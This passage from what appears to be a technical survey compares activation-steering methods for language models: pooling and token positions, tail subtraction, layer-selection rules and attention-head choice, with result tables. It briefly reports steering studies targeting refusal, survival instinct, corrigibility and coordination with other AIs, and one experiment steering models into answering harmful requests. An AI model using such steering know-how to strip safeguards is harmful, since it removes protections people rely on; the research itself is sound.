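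| Source text | Pooling | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
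| Answer only | Mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The better pooling rule depends on whether the source text includes the answer. Last-token pooling leads by 0.143 when the text stops at the prompt, while mean pooling leads by 0.178 when the text includes the answer. Mean pooling also did better for Kirtane and Huang, whose source texts included worked answers.

The best source overall is less clear. On Qwen, the mean over prompt and answer beat the end of the prompt. On Gemma, the end of the prompt led because of two of the five methods, principal component analysis without negative examples (0.430 against 0.102) and sparse autoencoder features (0.702 against 0.532). With the difference of means, the mean over prompt and answer was slightly ahead, 0.786 to 0.767.

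The overall score also gives the four families of targets equal weight, so refusal and nonsense, with 80 and 70 test questions, make up half of it. Refusal depends heavily on the reading position. With the difference of means on Gemma, vectors from the end of the prompt produced refusals in 54% of cases, against 5% for the mean over the prompt and 4% for the end of a finished answer. For everyday things, however, the end of a finished answer did best, with 85% against 71% for the end of the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the useful signal fades once the target has appeared. Perhaps the results differ because a model usually refuses at the start of a response but can mention an everyday thing, such as a cat, anywhere in it.

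The best score from a grid of settings can overstate how well a method works, so Ye and colleagues also chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others. The end of the prompt still beat the mean over answers by 0.20 to 0.29, depending on the model. They did not repeat this check for the mean over prompt and answer, which was closer to the end of the prompt in performance. With a second, more lenient judge, the average success rate rose from 0.20 to 0.63 for answers alone and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the end of the prompt. The absolute success rates are therefore not very informative, but answers alone remained the weakest source.

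### Prompts that stop just short of the target

Ye and colleagues wrote source texts that end in an unfinished answer, to bring the model closer to the behaviour. For the target "dog", one text contains an instruction to write short sentences about dogs, a question about mornings, and the unfinished answer "Mornings feel easier when I see my". A second version replaces the instruction with three complete examples, and a third includes both. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

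| What comes before the unfinished answer | Last token (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 48.3 | 39.7 |
| Three examples | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Instruction and three examples | 55.1 | 45.9 |

The combined version improved on the plain prompt's 47.6%. But examples alone did barely better than the mean over answers (19.8%), even though these texts also stop just before the target. Ye and colleagues suggest that examples alone may not reliably get the model to prepare the behaviour. Alternatively, the high scores may come largely from the explicit instruction, since every high-scoring source includes one. The instruction is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the examples-only source scored 0.78 with the second judge, well above the 0.63 for answers.

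Ye and colleagues then tested tasks in which the behaviour ends as soon as it appears, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. Across 16 such tasks with 958 questions, all three boundary sources steered far better than a mean over texts that included the answer. However, the texts and pooling rules also differed. The boundary texts had instructions, examples or both, while the other texts contained only a pair such as "big" and "small". Keeping the instruction and examples and reading just after "small" would isolate the effect of position.

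They also removed from each answer-based vector $v$ its component along a boundary direction $u$, leaving $v - \frac{v^\top u}{\|u\|^2}u$. Success fell by 35% to 41% of its original value for vectors from prompt and answer, and by 26% to 36% for vectors from answers alone. The two kinds of source thus share part of their signal, but more than half of the steering effect remained. Some overlap is expected between any two vectors that steer towards the same target.

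### Tail subtraction

A boundary state also reflects the final question and the unfinished answer. Ye and colleagues call these the tail and remove their influence by running the tail on its own. If $c_i$ is the instruction and examples in source text $i$, and $t_i$ is its tail, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell^{\text{last}}(c_i \oplus t_i) - h_\ell^{\text{last}}(t_i)\right]$$

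where $h_\ell^{\text{last}}$ is the activation at the last token. In effect, this is a difference of means in which each negative text ends in exactly the same tokens as its positive partner. If the full text gives (5, 3) and the tail alone gives (4, 0), the pair contributes (1, 3). Ordinary negatives have neutral instructions and a different unfinished answer, which adds unrelated differences.

| Vector method | Model | No negatives | Ordinary negatives | Tail subtraction |
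|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Gemma | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Mean | Llama | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Mean | Qwen | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |
| Principal component | Gemma | 0.613 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Principal component | Llama | 0.226 | 0.475 | 0.590 |
| Principal component | Qwen | 0.517 | 0.650 | 0.770 |

Tail subtraction scored highest in every row. On Gemma, its gain over ordinary negatives overstates its practical benefit, because the difference of means had already reached 0.786 with plain prompts and answers. These scores are again the best from a grid, and the test on separate questions did not include tail subtraction.

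Ye and colleagues expected larger gains where the tail accounts for more of the boundary state. The cosine similarity between full and tail-only activations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.77 on Gemma, 0.82 on Qwen and 0.55 on Llama. They report that Llama gained least, but in every comparison in their figures, either Gemma or Qwen gained least.

### Which token at the end of the prompt?

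Chat models wrap the user's text in a template whose last few tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn. The number of these tokens varies between models, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out, so "the end of the prompt" can refer to several positions. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, compared four of these positions in Llama-3.1-8B: a marker that opens the turn's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline.

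The study used 512 concepts, including fears, moods and "topophiles", people who love a particular place. For each concept, the researchers took 400 prompts about general statements and added a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" to half of them. They trained a regression model to distinguish the prompts with the prefix from those without it, using the activations at one token, and derived the steering vector from that model.

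Their attention-guided method chooses the token separately at each layer. It looks for the token $t$ that pays the most attention to the prefix,

$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{j=1}^{P} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$$

where $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention from token $t$ to token $j$ at layer $\ell$ in prompt $p$, and the first $P$ tokens are the prefix. The reasoning is that a token with more attention to the prefix should carry more of the concept. Trying every combination of four tokens over 32 layers would be impossible, whereas the model computes attention anyway. The table gives steering scores in percent.

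| Token read | Average | Fears | Moods | Topophiles | Personas | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 61.3 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 |
| "assistant" | 26.6 | 9.3 | 78.8 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 |
| Closing marker | 49.3 | 10.3 | 99.0 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 |
| Newline | 39.9 | 12.1 | 96.9 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 78.2 | 72.7 | 99.0 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 |

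The steering score is the share of five test questions per concept that the steered model answers in line with the concept, with each question counted at its best steering strength. For fears, reading activations at the closing marker instead of the opening marker, two tokens earlier, cuts the score from 74.5% to 10.3%. For moods, the closing marker is much better. The difference of means shows a similar drop for fears, from 72.5% to 5.9%, so the regression method is not responsible. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who choose the token by attention, average 78.2%. They compare this with the closing marker's 49.3%, a gain of 29 points, because earlier work had used that token. The gain over the best fixed token, the opening marker at 61.3%, is 17 points.

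The newline is the last token before the response, so it is what Ye and colleagues call the boundary state. It averaged only 39.9%, so being close to the response is evidently not enough. Perhaps the last tokens of a template mostly represent how to begin an answer, which is more useful for steering toward a mood than toward a fear of marriage.

Multiple-choice questions are a clearer case of a boundary state that represents the wrong thing. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested a CAA direction after changing which label stood for which answer. When the direction was read just before the answer, it mainly pushed the model towards a particular answer slot (an effect of 0.218) and hardly towards an answer's meaning (0.017). Reading at the end of the scenario, before the question and choices, reduced the slot effect by 98%. The effect on meaning also fell, to 0.007, so the earlier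 position removed an artefact without giving a useful direction.

### Averaging over the response

Other researchers take activations from the response itself. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for ten human values, such as tradition and achievement. They had models answer questions from 26,334 real user queries, with and without a system prompt that named a value, and sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each response and took the difference between the two groups' means.

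To check whether this average discards information, they recomputed the vectors from only five tokens at the start, middle or end of each response. The table gives the change in score on a values questionnaire scored from 1 to 6.

| Model | System prompt | All tokens | First 5 | Middle 5 | Last 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | +2.43 | +2.10 | +0.13 | +0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | +2.84 | +2.29 | +0.81 | +1.29 |
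| Llama-3.1-8B | No | +1.42 | −0.12 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | +1.88 | +0.62 | −1.76 | −1.20 |

Han and colleagues conclude that information about values is spread over the whole response. But the first five tokens came closest to the full average in every row of the table, which fits the idea that the start of the response matters most. The comparison included no prompt tokens and used a single steering strength. On Llama, vectors from the middle of the response lowered scores by 1.4 to 1.8 points. A vector with little information about a value should have little effect, but these pushed the score towards the bottom of the scale, so they may have been too strong.

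Averaging over responses is also common in work on persona vectors, which steer character traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages over all response tokens and keeps only pairs in which a language model rated the trait at 50 or more out of 100 in one response and below 50 in the other. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise uses only generated tokens, from samples that score above 50 for both coherence and strength of persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) collects vectors from the response average, the first generated token and the last prompt token, but its experiments use those from the last prompt token.

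Even for texts without a response, averaging activations over all tokens can work better than using the last token. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), each source text consists of a persona instruction and some content. Averaging over the whole text changed the persona more strongly than using the last token or averaging over the instruction alone. This contradicts the results of Ye and colleagues for prompts, where the last token worked better than the mean on all three models.

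### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Ye and colleagues' answer-only condition represents persona-vector methods poorly. It removes the prompt, so the model processes a cheerful answer without the request for cheerfulness. Persona-vector methods generally keep the prompt in context while averaging over the response. The closest condition that keeps the prompt averages over both the prompt and the answer. With the difference of means, this condition scored 0.969 for moods and styles on Gemma, against 0.934 for the end of the prompt and 0.670 for the mean over answers alone. For these targets, which are the kind persona work studies, the evidence is therefore much closer to agreement than the overall averages suggest.

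The behaviours also differ. A value or a mood can affect every sentence, which favours averaging over the whole response, whereas a refusal depends mostly on how the response starts. The amount of data may matter too. An average of sixteen answers about evening habits or mornings retains much of their subject matter, while averaging thousands of responses on different subjects cancels most of it out.

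How the steering strength is chosen also affects the comparison. Ye and colleagues chose it separately for every source, which largely removes the effect of differences in vector length, while Han and colleagues used a fixed strength, which does not. An average over a response also differs from the single-token activations that the edit changes, so *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) plots both along its steering direction.

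A direct test would compare activations read at the last prompt token, the first few response tokens and the whole response, using the same responses with their prompts in context and choosing the steering strength separately for each reading position.

### Giving some source texts more weight

Most of these methods weight every source text equally, although some texts express the behaviour more clearly than others. Persona work handles this crudely, using thresholds to discard weak examples. Davarmanesh and colleagues labelled each prompt containing the prefix with the chosen token's attention to the prefix, rather than with 1. This raised their average on Llama-3.1-8B from 78.2% to 94.8%. On Llama-3.1-70B, however, it lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%, and it gave a slight gain only when they used three times as many prompts.

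Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, weight texts with influence functions, which estimate how training on a text would change a model's behaviour. The method needs no actual training. It first finds the direction $q$ in the space of the model's weights that makes completions with the concept more likely than completions without it. The score of text $z$ at a given layer is then

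$$S(z) = -\,q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, g(z)$$

where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the text, so $-g(z)$ is the direction in which training on it would move the weights. The matrix $G$ approximates the curvature, meaning how sharply the model's predictions change as its weights move in each direction, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse discounts changes that would disturb many other predictions. A text therefore scores highly if training on it would strengthen the concept with little effect on anything else.

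Dixon and colleagues standardise the scores within each layer to get $\hat S$, then weight each text in proportion to $e^{\hat S/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$, a text one standard deviation above average counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one. A large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal. They use these weights in Linear-AcT and in LinEAS, a related method that learns the edits at all layers together. The table shows the share of outputs that a language model judged toxic, and accuracy on MMLU.

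| Model | Method | Toxic, equal weights (%) | Toxic, influence weights (%) | MMLU, equal weights (%) | MMLU, influence weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear-AcT | 8.3 | 3.1 | 52.4 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | LinEAS | 9.5 | 1.8 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Linear-AcT | 25.7 | 17.7 | 51.7 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LinEAS | 10.1 | 5.2 | 55.4 | 55.4 |

The weights reduced toxicity with LinEAS without lowering MMLU accuracy. They also reduced it with Linear-AcT, but accuracy dropped sharply, in Llama's case almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The gains were smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where adding the weights to LinEAS lowered Gemma's toxicity only from 4.1% to 3.4%.

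Influence weights failed in one attempt to induce a concept. Linear-AcT with equal weights made Llama mention a chosen everyday object in 25% of outputs. With influence weights the rate was 3%, about the same as without steering, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 24 to about 185,000. Concentrating the weight on a few texts leaves less data for estimating each coordinate's shift and scale, which may be why the edit damaged the model so severely.

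## Choosing layers

The same source texts give a different steering vector at every layer, so a method must also choose whether to edit one layer, several or all of them, and which ones. This choice can determine whether steering helps or hurts. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3-8B towards conscientious answers one layer at a time. Steering early layers made almost no difference, steering layer 15 made the conscientious answer more probable, and steering some other layers made it less probable than in the unsteered model.

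Editing more layers does not always help. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, editing two layers raised the average probability of the wanted answer from 66.7% to 81.4%, but adding a third lowered it to 77.4%. Each edited layer received its vector at full strength, so the third layer also made the total edit larger.

### Which output to edit within a layer

In most current models, a layer updates the residual stream in two steps:

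$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h'))$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream entering the layer and $h''$ is the residual stream leaving it. A method can edit $h''$ or the output of the attention block, the feed-forward block, or a normalisation step.

Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the feed-forward output gives exactly the same $h''$ as adding it to the residual stream after the layer. Adding $v$ to the attention output also puts it into the residual stream, but the layer's feed-forward block then receives the changed value. An edit to the output of a normalisation step changes only the next block's input, so it affects the rest of the model through that block's output. The choice of location matters more for edits that rescale activations, because halving a block's output is a much smaller change than halving the whole residual stream.

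Gemma-2 models also normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. An edit at that point goes straight into the stream.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that Activation Transport worked best on the outputs of normalisation layers. A tentative explanation is that normalisation brings all tokens' vectors to roughly the same size, whereas in the raw residual stream some tokens have much larger activations than others. Linear-AcT fits its edit on pooled values but applies it to every token, so normalisation should make the values at single tokens more like the fitting data.

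### Why depth changes the effect

A vector may work badly in an early layer because the model has not yet computed the concept there. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) measured how far harmful and harmless prompts lie along a common direction in Qwen2.5-7B. In early layers, both groups were near zero and overlapped. They separated clearly in the middle layers and less clearly towards the end.

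The effect of an edit also depends on how many layers follow it. Later layers can build on an early edit or counteract it. An edit near the end can influence only the few layers that remain.

The residual stream also changes in size with depth, and with it the relative size of an edit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures this with a relative strength

$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

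where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $m_\ell$ the length of the steering vectors at layer $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ the average length of the unsteered residual stream there.

Relative size does not fully explain the effect of depth. Raj set $\eta$ to 0.20 at seven depths in four models, steered with one behaviour's vector, and measured the change in six other behaviours. The average change in the probability of an answer was 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. These are side effects, so the best depth for the intended effect could be somewhat different.

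### Searching on validation questions

Panickssery and colleagues chose CAA's layer by adding each vector at every layer of Llama 2 Chat in turn and measuring how the answers to held-out multiple-choice questions changed. The effect peaked in the middle layers, around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Raj turned this kind of sweep into a search in two stages. The study covers four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user), refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). For each behaviour, Raj computed the vectors on one set of questions, chose the layer on a second, and kept a third for the final test. The score $B(\alpha, \ell)$ is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two available answers. For each model and behaviour, the search goes as follows:

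1. Add the vector at every layer, at strengths −1 and +1, and find the layer with the largest difference $B(+1, \ell) - B(-1, \ell)$.
2. Take the nine layers centred on it.
3. Test each of the nine at strengths −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
4. At each layer, find the largest rise in the score at any positive strength and the largest fall at any negative strength. Choose the layer where the two add up to the most.

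With $\Delta B$ for the change from the unsteered score, the last step is

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\max_{\alpha>0}\Delta B(\alpha,\ell) + \max_{\alpha<0}\big(-\Delta B(\alpha,\ell)\big)\right]$$

For a 32-layer model, the scan takes 32 × 2 = 64 evaluations and the second stage takes 9 × 9 = 81, or 145 in total. Only 119 of these are distinct for each behaviour, because strength 0 gives the same unsteered model at all nine layers and the scan has already covered strengths −1 and +1. Testing all nine strengths at all 32 layers would take 257 distinct evaluations. Each evaluation uses the whole validation set, which has 68 questions for corrigibility and 300 for sycophancy.

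The table shows the layers that Raj's search selected, counting from 0. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and the others have 32.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
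| Coordination with other AIs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

In the 32-layer models, 15 of the 21 searches selected layer 13, and another three selected a layer right next to it. In Qwen, five of the seven searches selected layer 18. One search per model might therefore do nearly as well as seven, although Raj concludes that each behaviour needs its own layer. The selected layers alone don't show whether it would, because a neighbouring layer may score almost the same or much worse. Comparing the gain at each selected layer with the gain at layer 13 would show how much the separate searches help.

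The search did not noticeably overfit the validation questions. After Raj had also chosen the strengths, the average gain was 0.125 on validation questions and 0.124 on new ones. However, the score covers only multiple-choice answers, and the layer that shifts these most may not be the best for free text. Raj also fixed the layer before looking at damage to other capabilities, so a layer with a slightly smaller effect would not be chosen even if it did much less damage.

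Adding up the effects in both directions can favour a worse layer for someone who wants to steer in only one. Suppose one layer can raise the score by 0.20 and lower it by 0.02, while another can move it by 0.12 either way. The rule picks the second, although the first is better for strengthening the behaviour. The scan also uses a single strength in each direction. Strength 1 is a larger relative edit at some layers than at others, so a good layer that needs a stronger edit may never enter the window of nine.

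### Agreement among the differences

Other rules choose layers from the activations alone. They need no steering trials, because the source texts have already passed through every layer.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, look for layers where the individual differences between paired texts point the same way. For each concept they combine five pairs of opposed prompts with 100 questions, which gives $N = 500$ differences per layer. They read the activations at the last prompt token, before the model starts to answer. With $\hat v_i$ for the $i$th difference scaled to length 1, the prompt-boundary alignment of a layer is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of differences:

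$$A(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\hat v_i^\top \hat v_j$$

The steering vector itself comes from elsewhere, since Robertson and colleagues average the activations of the response tokens, which worked better for steering.

The rule narrows the search for a layer, but a search is still needed. Robertson and colleagues used an optimiser that chooses each new combination of layer and strength based on earlier results, with 50 trials per run. They compared a search over all layers with one over the 15 best-aligned layers, for 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The restricted search took 8.2 trials on average to come within 5% of the best score in its run, compared with 13.7 for the full search. Restricting the search changed the final score by only 0.16 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

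Part of the saving must come from having fewer layers to search. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, has 80 layers, so with nine strengths, restricting the search to 15 layers cuts 720 combinations to 135. Any other 15 layers would shrink the search by the same amount. Comparing the results with those from an optimiser given 15 layers from the middle of the model would isolate the value of alignment.

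The restriction noticeably hurt steering for 8 of the 60 model-concept combinations, by up to 10.8 points. Most of these failures occurred when alignment at the last prompt token and alignment in the response peaked at different layers. Such failures result from choosing the layer with one set of activations and computing the vector from another. Both alignment profiles are available before any steering, so Robertson and colleagues recommend checking them and searching more widely when their peaks differ.

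Alignment also doesn't measure how hard a concept is to steer once the search has reached a good layer. Robertson and colleagues therefore calculate granularity, the ratio of the agreement among prompt pairs for the same question to the overall agreement. High granularity means that prompt pairs for the same question give similar directions but the direction changes from question to question, so a single vector has to be a compromise. Granularity had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of trials needed and −0.46 with the best score, so it explains about a fifth of the variation in either.

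### The spread of the differences

TopoSteer, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, starts from the same kind of differences but measures how far apart they are. It first standardises every coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over all the source texts. It then treats each pair's difference as a point and connects all the points by the shortest possible network of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree. The score of a layer is the total length of the network,

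$$s_\ell = \sum_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{MST}(\Delta_\ell)} \|e\|$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is the set of differences at layer $\ell$ and $\|e\|$ the length of one connecting line. The method edits the layers with the longest networks. A variant scales every difference to length 1 first, so that only directions count.

An invented example with three pairs of texts shows how the rule differs from alignment. The standardisation step is left out for simplicity.

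| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (4, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) | (4, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) |
| Steering vector (their mean) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Alignment | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Length of the spanning tree | 2 | 6 |
| Length with differences scaled to 1 | 0.49 | 1.26 |

Both layers give the same steering vector. Alignment favours layer A, where the three pairs agree, and TopoSteer favours layer B, where they don't.

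Nguyen and colleagues contrast their score mainly with class separation, which LayerNavigator uses. LayerNavigator is an earlier rule, published in 2025, that adds two terms:

$$S_\ell = \frac{v^\top S_b v}{v^\top S_t v} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(v, \delta_i)$$

The matrix $S_b$ describes the spread between the two classes, $S_t$ describes the total spread, and $\delta_i$ is the difference for pair $i$. The first term is high when the classes separate well along the steering vector $v$, and the second is high when the individual differences point along $v$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the class means stay fixed and the variation between examples grows, the spanning tree gets longer while the separation term falls. The two criteria can therefore rank layers in opposite orders. The proof does not show which order is better for steering, but intuition favours layers with less variation,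 since a mean represents its examples less well when they are more spread out.

The rules were tested on six sets of yes-or-no questions about character traits and goals, with about 700 pairs for building the vectors and 100 questions for evaluation. Each rule was used to choose one, two or three layers in five models, with the steering strength always set to 1. The table gives the probability of the wanted answer, averaged over the three layer counts and computed from the test results.

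| Rule | All five models (%) | Without Qwen2.5-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| Class separation alone | 77.1 | 81.6 |
| Random layers from the middle third | 77.5 | 81.2 |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| TopoSteer | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| TopoSteer, differences scaled to length 1 | 81.5 | 82.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 combinations of model and number of layers, tied in one and lost in four, but this result is for the variant with scaled differences. The main version won seven, tied one and lost seven. The variant leads LayerNavigator by 2.7 points, but by only 0.5 points when Qwen2.5-3B is excluded. A single random draw of middle layers achieves more than 60% of the best rule's gain over no steering.

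The result for Qwen2.5-3B may reflect the strength of the edit more than the choice of layers. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23, and the probability of the wanted answer fell from 69.4% to 51.6%. "Yes" and "No" are the right answer equally often in these datasets, so a model that ignored the question would score about 50%. Perplexity nearly doubled, from 5.1 to 9.7. Both results suggest that the edit was too strong, and a weaker one at the same layers might have worked. The TopoSteer variant chose layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and reached 84.9%. An edit that late may be enough to steer a yes-or-no answer but not a long one.

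TopoSteer may succeed simply because it favors late layers. In Nguyen and colleagues' illustrated example, the differences are tightly packed at layer 0 and spread out with depth, which raises the score. Comparing TopoSteer with a rule that always picks the same late layer would test whether the spanning tree adds anything.

The yes-or-no format also affects the differences. When "Yes" shows the behaviour in some pairs and "No" in others, the two answer words push the differences in opposite directions, and the points split into two clumps. These opposite shifts cancel out in the mean, but the line connecting the clumps still adds to the spanning tree's total length. Nguyen and colleagues therefore report the share of that length that comes from the longest line. For one task they removed the yes-or-no direction, and the five highest-scoring layers stayed the same, so this artefact did not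 determine the choice of layers for that task.

### Class means with opposite signs

Dang and Ngo use a yes-or-no criterion for each layer. They compute the difference of means at every layer and choose the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others as a single direction $\hat d$ for the whole model. They then project the mean activation of each class onto it and edit layer $\ell$ only if

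$$(\mu_+^{(\ell)}\cdot\hat d)\,(\mu_-^{(\ell)}\cdot\hat d) < 0$$

In other words, the two class means must lie on opposite sides of zero. The rule typically selects about half of the layers.

Zero is an arbitrary dividing line for this purpose. A layer qualifies if its class means project to 3 and −1 along $\hat d$, but not if they project to 5 and 1, although the gap is 4 in both cases. A layer with projections of 0.1 and −0.1 also qualifies, even though the classes hardly differ.

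Dang and Ngo compared their rule for selecting layers with using a random half of the layers, the first half, the second half, and all layers. They kept the rest of the edit, which rotates activations towards the chosen direction, the same. They measured how often the steered model gave harmful answers to harmful requests, and concluded that performance drops dramatically without their rule.

The design favours that conclusion in two ways. Dang and Ngo chose the rotation angle that gave the most harmful answers under their own rule and used it for every alternative. Editing every layer changes the model about twice as much as editing half of them, so it probably needs a smaller angle. They also picked the three test models because these had steered well in the main experiments and showed clear patterns of opposite signs. A fairer test would choose the angle separately for each rule and include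 models with a weak pattern.

### Does clean geometry predict good steering?

Every rule for choosing layers without steering trials relies on some visible property of the activations to identify the layers where an edit will work. Separation between the classes is the most natural candidate, but it is a poor guide. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, choosing layers by separation alone worked about as well as choosing at random from the middle third. In Agarwal's benchmark, the classes were easiest to tell apart at Llama's last layer, where steering had almost no effect.

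Alignment has better support. In a coarse sweep over every fifth layer at three strengths, Robertson and colleagues found that strong steering was more common at well-aligned layers. But the success of the TopoSteer variant is hard to reconcile with this, because the variant roughly favours layers where the differences are more spread out, and more spread means less alignment. For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance between two differences is exactly $2(1 - A)$, where $A$ is their alignment.

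The experiments differ enough that both results could hold. Robertson and colleagues read activations before the answer and judged free text, while Nguyen and colleagues read them at the answer word, standardised every coordinate, and scored yes-or-no questions at one fixed strength. Still, two opposite rules can't both reflect a general law about where steering works. Each may only avoid bad layers, such as the very early ones, in its own setting.

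Raj steered with one behaviour's vector and measured another behaviour's score, which gives indirect evidence on the same question. The cosine similarity between the two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change in the score. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cosine similarity was therefore somewhat informative about the direction of an effect but almost uninformative about its size, and choosing a layer depends mostly on size. However, the test compared behaviours at given depths, not layers for a given behaviour.

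### What a fair comparison needs

A new rule for choosing layers should at least beat a fixed middle layer. The layers in Raj's table suggest a depth of about 42% for Llama and Mistral models and 67% for Qwen2.5 7B, so the baseline should be a layer found once for each model. Random middle layers are a weaker baseline, especially if only one is drawn. Comparisons should also use a steering strength tuned separately for each rule, because a single shared strength can make a good layer look ineffective.

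The other natural baseline is a short search over layers, which takes little compute on multiple-choice questions. Computing the vectors from 700 pairs takes 1,400 runs of the model, one for each text. Testing a layer at one strength on 50 questions takes 50 runs, so scanning all 32 layers takes 1,600, about as many as computing the vectors. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer's main version with W2S-Multi, which learns from steering trials and picks layers separately for each prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% against TopoSteer's 78.9%, but took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks instead of 8.4.

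For free text, each trial requires the model to write full answers and a second model to judge them, so a rule that saves even five trials is useful. Searching over combinations of layers quickly becomes too large a task, since there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32, and each combination can be tried at different strengths.

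## Choosing attention heads and single coordinates

Researchers can choose a layer by running a few dozen steering trials, but a model has too many attention heads and coordinates to test each one this way. LLaMA-7B, the model on which Li and colleagues developed ITI, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads, and each head's output has 128 coordinates. Most methods therefore score heads and coordinates by class separation (how well their activations distinguish texts with a property from texts without it) and edit only those that score well.

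### Three separation scores

ITI measures separation with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. For every head, Li and colleagues fit

$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top x)$$

where $x$ is the head's output at the last token of a question and its answer, $w$ is a vector of learned weights, and $p(x)$ is the estimated probability that the answer is true. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with several true and false answers to each. They trained the probes on four fifths of the 5,918 question-answer pairs and ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance (50%). The best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

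ITI adds $\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$ to the output of each of the $K$ highest-ranked heads, where $\theta$ is a direction of length 1, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. Their main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Using 5% of the questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.4%. On Alpaca, a version of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, ITI raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

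Li and colleagues also compared their choice of heads with two alternatives, tuning the steering strength separately for each. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| What the method edits | Best strength | True and informative (%) | True (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 30.5 | 31.6 | 2.16 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 2.19 |
| Coordinates with the largest weights in one large probe | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 4.01 |
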